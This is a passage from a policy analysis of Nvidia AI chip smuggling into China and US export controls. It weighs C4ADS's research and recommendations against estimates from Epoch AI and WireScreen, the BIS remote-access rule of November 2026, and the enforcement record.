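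Nvidia's account has changed more. In October 2025 a spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed several times and found "no evidence of diversion", and described it as "a small commercial cloud" with no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia also told the newspaper that Megaspeed had not placed an order for months, but did not explain why. The Department of Justice later disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list four months before Rizzo's statement. Nvidia may have stopped selling as a precaution and still believed what Rizzo said, but its failure to mention the list makes its assurances hard to rely on.

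Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. His defence is that Nvidia did not know. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the company had been told, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026).

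### American hardware in Xinjiang

Much of the American hardware in China's surveillance system can be obtained without smuggling. *Hardwired Repression*, which C4ADS (2026) published in May, describes the monitoring of students at the Yanqi Vocational Technical School, run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. A 2024 contract specifies American processors, graphics cards and facial recognition hardware for a system that tracks students' movements, meals and curfew compliance in real time.

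Kondi treats the unrestricted sale of such chips as a gap in the rules. I agree where surveillance is concerned, because monitoring a school takes far less computing power than training a large AI model. Stopping all smuggling of A100s would not affect the Yanqi system.

Kondi's other case study is China Telecom Xinjiang, a subsidiary of the state-owned operator on OFAC's list. It runs at least four data centres in the region, holds contracts with the same paramilitary corps and serves bodies designated as military or intelligence agencies. The evidence covers the company's ownership and customers but does not establish that the data centres contain restricted chips.

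### Why the counts differ

The corporate-data company WireScreen has used procurement records to study sales to the Chinese military and government. Its report, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), draws on more than 3,800 records to trace a network of 374 companies, including shell firms and commercial intermediaries. Many notices named Nvidia products openly, and some appeared on the military's official procurement channels. In other records, American chips were disguised inside "domestic" Chinese servers. Costello concludes that the export controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the military's access.

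About 500 of the records involved military units seeking Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of these are necessarily breaches, because the records run from 2019 to 2025, so some predate the controls, and a unit that seeks a chip may not get it. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang has said China's military does not rely on Nvidia's chips. The records sit uneasily with his claim because they show that many units wanted the chips, but they do not establish how much the military depends on them.

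WireScreen's work supports C4ADS's finding that Chinese state buyers still seek restricted chips, but it is not fully independent evidence, because C4ADS used WireScreen's data to identify Unigroup Guoxin's parent company and cites WireScreen for the Minzu University contract.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's computing capacity, so CAICT's four A100s equal a little over one H100.

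Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, a share influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI blended the two results to produce its final estimate.

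C4ADS's figure of 56 chips does not conflict with this number, because it counts only chips named in the published contracts of universities and research institutions over six and a half months. Epoch AI's estimate covers every kind of buyer over a much longer period, including private technology companies that don't need to publish tenders. It also uses a different unit. In physical chips, Epoch AI's median is about 466,000.

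The 56 may not all be among the smuggled chips. Some may have entered China before the controls, and some of the contracts may date from January 2026, after Epoch AI's cut-off. A small number of openly documented purchases is therefore consistent with either a small or a very large black market.

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, or up to 1.5 million chips, had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. That estimate is above the top of Epoch AI's range for physical chips, about 1.1 million, but it was published almost a year after the period Epoch AI studied.

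Epoch AI's estimate depends more on the outcome of a few investigations. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions in its database. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. The other is Megaspeed, for which Epoch AI counts about 111,000 H100-equivalents, based on the 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not catalogue. Its model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China. Locating them would test the estimate better than finding many more university contracts.

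## What C4ADS says about enforcement, and how it holds up

Varun Vira, who runs C4ADS, has said little in public about chips or export controls. His main statement on security policy is *Constructive Disruption* (Johnson, Vira and Ewing 2019), a white paper he wrote with his predecessor and C4ADS's then chief of analysis. *Constructive Disruption* argues that the growth of public data has eroded governments' advantage in information, and that public records are often more useful than classified ones because they are easier to share. An agency can seldom show secret intelligence to a bank or a foreign police force, but it can give both a company filing, and each can then use its own powers against the same target. The paper does not discuss chips or which goods a government should control.

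C4ADS's views on technology controls come instead from its analysts, mainly Garcia on Russia and Kondi on Nvidia chips, and from unsigned documents. Mollie Zapata, who directed the human security program in 2024, said in a C4ADS statement that the chip research aimed to undermine China's access to products used for mass surveillance. C4ADS's advice, which is mostly about smuggling, doesn't fit that aim well, because the school surveillance Kondi described in Xinjiang ran on unrestricted chips.

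### The 2026 recommendations

C4ADS made its recommendations on chips in the unsigned fact sheet of July 2026 and in Kondi's *Covert Compute* two months later. C4ADS wants BIS to consistently enforce checks on resellers and other intermediaries, and to work with governments in Southeast Asia. It also wants sellers to verify who has the chips after a sale as well as before it, and chip makers to treat compliance as a continuing duty. The fact sheet gives each of its recommendations a sentence or two and doesn't estimate the cost.

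C4ADS acknowledges that BIS already requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain and has published warning signs for resellers, so its complaint about intermediaries is about enforcement. Its best evidence is the contract for four A100s won by Unigroup Guoxin, which was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. But Unigroup Guoxin was the last seller in the chain and was inside China, where BIS has little practical power. A check would have had to catch an earlier sale, which C4ADS has not identified.

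The Supermicro case is better evidence. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker sent chips to a pass-through company, which redirected the servers to China. If that is true, a check by those employees would have been worthless, and someone outside the company needed to do the checking.

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined BIS's enforcement and four American chipmakers whose products kept turning up in Russian weapons. The staff found that BIS did not require chip companies' compliance programs to contain any specific elements or undergo outside review. They had already recommended that BIS require both, impose larger fines and charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate clear warning signs. The report is stronger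 support for a continuing duty on chipmakers than C4ADS's contracts, which show who bought chips but not what Nvidia did to prevent the sales.

The case for checks after sale rests mainly on Megaspeed. Nobody has established where the about 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count are, and that uncertainty is a good reason to check again after delivery.

C4ADS does not explain what such a check would involve. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes methods that governments could introduce in about a year. Some confirm where a chip is, and others confirm who has access to it or what they use it for. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) also favours one of these methods, although it puts more weight on American chipmakers' market position. Buyers in countries of concern would have to agree to activate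 location verification technology before they could get a licence. Location verification could help settle whether Megaspeed's chips left Malaysia, but it would not identify customers who used them remotely.

Kondi's 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia support the call for cooperation with other governments and justify asking customs officials in those countries to look more closely. But 50 shipments are too few to show where diversion is worst, and India is outside Southeast Asia, the region the fact sheet singles out.

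### What sanctions can do

C4ADS's earlier work on Russia contains three arguments about sanctions. The first is that sanctioning one company in a conglomerate misses its sister companies. Poly Technologies owns 95% of Poly Aviation Technologies, so a rule extending sanctions to majority-owned subsidiaries would cover both, but it would miss Surpass Commercial, which belongs directly to the parent group. Garcia found Surpass through shared executives. Surpass's trade also resembled that of Poly Technologies, which had sent almost identical vibration systems to Surpass's customer in Kazan before 2014.

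That is good evidence that the gap exists, but eleven shipments from one firm cannot show how common it is. Shared executives also do not prove that Surpass was acting for Poly Technologies.

Garcia also concluded in 2023 that sanctions had failed to deter China from trading with Russia's defence industry, and that it might take "real financial hardship" to do so. The 21 shipments that Poly Technologies sent after the invasion show that trade continued, but they are a weak test of deterrence, because the American measures then in force were not designed to stop a Chinese company from selling Chinese or Russian helicopter parts to Russia. The State Department had sanctioned Poly Technologies in 2013 over transfers involving Iran, North Korea or Syria, but those sanctions lapsed after two years. In 2014 BIS cut the company off from controlled American goods by putting it on the Entity List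 for trying to supply China's own army. Further State Department sanctions in January 2022 barred its products from the United States.

The third argument is more modest, and it is the best supported of C4ADS's claims about sanctions. In its statement on the Belarus study, C4ADS accepts that sanctions alone probably cannot halt supplies to Russian arms makers, but maintains that they make procurement slower and more expensive. The Belarusian delivery data cannot confirm this because they don't show what the goods would have cost without sanctions. There is better support in the evidence that Russia paid well above normal prices for chips early in the war. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024) also found that export controls had some effect on trade, but that Russia could still import large amounts of what its military needed.

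### The rule of November 2026

Two months after *Covert Compute*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules for AI chips. Two parts of its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, are relevant to C4ADS's advice.

Under one part of the rule, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that restricted chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent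 to roughly 760 H100s. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media.

The other part requires a licence to send restricted chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is American and the parties meet reporting requirements. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary would not have qualified for this exemption, so BIS could have examined its purchases before the servers arrived.

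C4ADS traced routes through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, but only Malaysia is on the new list of five. The rule also restores licence requirements for BIS's older country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. As of 2025, Vietnam was in D:1 and India was in none of the three. If that is still so, a shipment to Vietnam needs a licence and most shipments to India do not. Sending restricted chips onward from any of these countries to China already required a licence. The new rule therefore helps on the Malaysian route by giving BIS an earlier point at which to refuse a licence, but it may leave the Indian route much as it was.

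The rule goes part of the way towards requiring checks after sale. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any Chinese ownership. If a data centre starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Compliance is therefore a continuing duty, as Kondi recommended, though much of it falls on data centres. But the rule's summary does not describe routine visits or location checks to confirm that the chips are still there.

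BIS's approach to other governments is also harsher than the coordination C4ADS had in mind. BIS plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may impose import restrictions or lower their status in the export control system. Threats may get faster results, but customs officials who resent them have less reason to share records.

Nvidia responded to the rule immediately by asking its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *US chip curbs* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites sources who told the Financial Times that the company was still working out how to comply. The halt suggests that Nvidia can close a route quickly when it has reason to, but stopping shipments affects lawful buyers as well as smugglers.

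C4ADS's fact sheet describes denial as the default for the highest-performance chips bound for China, but leaves out an earlier rule change. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it considers applications for certain chips case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped for use in the United States, and require the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Future counts of chips in Chinese contracts will have to allow for licensed sales.

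### Objections

Some critics doubt that the controls are worth enforcing so strictly. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that the government should combine narrow restrictions with steady investment in innovation. The controls also reduce American companies' sales and may speed up Chinese chipmaking. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by CSIS, where Vira once worked, warns that they have led China to redouble its subsidies.

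Supporters reply that the controls are mainly meant to limit China's computing power for AI, and that delay is valuable in itself. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats controls and investment at home as two halves of one strategy, which is close to Wessner's position. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that controls had kept China from closing the gap in computing power. He argued that the first country whose AI systems can substantially speed up their own improvement may gain a permanent lead.

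Selling more chips might not keep China dependent on American technology either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to China has not visibly changed China's efforts to build its own AI industry but helps Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term.

C4ADS has little to add to this dispute because its records do not measure lost sales or the progress of Chinese chipmakers. Its findings matter whether or not controls can secure a lasting lead, because smuggling shortens even a temporary delay.

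A more practical objection is that BIS lacks the staff to do what C4ADS asks. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS could not afford enough checks on foreign buyers and relied on core computer systems built in 2006. In February 2026 David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that resources were still "spread thin" despite some new money, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. The administration had proposed a 123% increase in funding. Requiring companies to pay for outside reviews would take some work off BIS, and free research from groups such as C4ADS also helps. But the November rule gives BIS five more countries' licence applications to process.

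Traders can also replace a listed company with a new one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) describes a "continually evolving" network of intermediaries, shell companies and payment systems, much of it running through Hong Kong. Garcia's search for shared officers can find a replacement company if it has the same officers, but not if the traders hire a stranger to sign the papers. Listing is more useful against a large manufacturer or data-centre operator, which cannot easily start again under another name, than against a Hong Kong trading firm with one director and a rented address.

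Publishing the method could lead traders to hide their shipments better. In 2023, Garcia saw no sign that Poly Technologies had disguised its shipments to Russia, and suggested that traders had paid little attention to customs data because so few people could analyse it on a large scale. Johnson and colleagues had already noted that corrupt regimes take incriminating records offline, which is partly why C4ADS keeps its own copies.

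So far there is little evidence that C4ADS's publications have caused such losses. China had stopped publishing detailed trade records about four years before *Trade Secrets*. Chinese institutions still named restricted Nvidia chips in their contracts in 2025 and 2026, well after *The New York Times* had reported on such documents. C4ADS reduces the risk by withholding some source documents.

### Enforcement actions

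C4ADS has often claimed to have helped with enforcement without naming the cases. Johnson and colleagues credit it with contributing to more than 34 sanctions and 120 arrests over two years, as well as $2 billion in frozen or seized assets. In *Trade Secrets*, Garcia writes that C4ADS's methods had supported more than ten American and international law enforcement actions against Chinese entities in the previous year. Neither document identifies the cases, so outsiders cannot check the totals.

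Poly Technologies is the clearest named case in Garcia's line of work. On 12 June 2024 the US sanctioned it along with more than 300 other people and organisations for supporting Russia's war. C4ADS's *US Sanctions Poly Technologies for Enabling War in Ukraine* (2024) says its analysts had reported on the company in 2022 and 2023, and that C4ADS "first identified" it in 2022. That can only be true of the shipments, since the US first sanctioned the company in 2013. The reports were public and directly relevant, so officials may well have used them, but C4ADS cites no official who says so.

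The same announcement mentions two Turkish suppliers, Minyon and SSGCTM, that C4ADS had also investigated. C4ADS's report on them was due the following week, so its publication cannot have prompted the sanctions, although C4ADS may have shared its findings privately. The action against the Iranian company Sahara Thunder is a stronger example, because C4ADS says it helped two agencies build that case.

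C4ADS's influence is harder to trace on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Megaspeed to the Entity List two months after *Covert Compute*, but Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024. The November rule overlaps with Kondi's advice, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council and does not mention C4ADS.

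Some of the effects may come through publicity instead. In February 2023 Poly Group's arts business closed its Vancouver gallery and a nearby office. According to Garcia, Canadian news outlets suggested a connection to C4ADS's findings about Poly Technologies. The company had not announced the closures, so the connection is only a guess.
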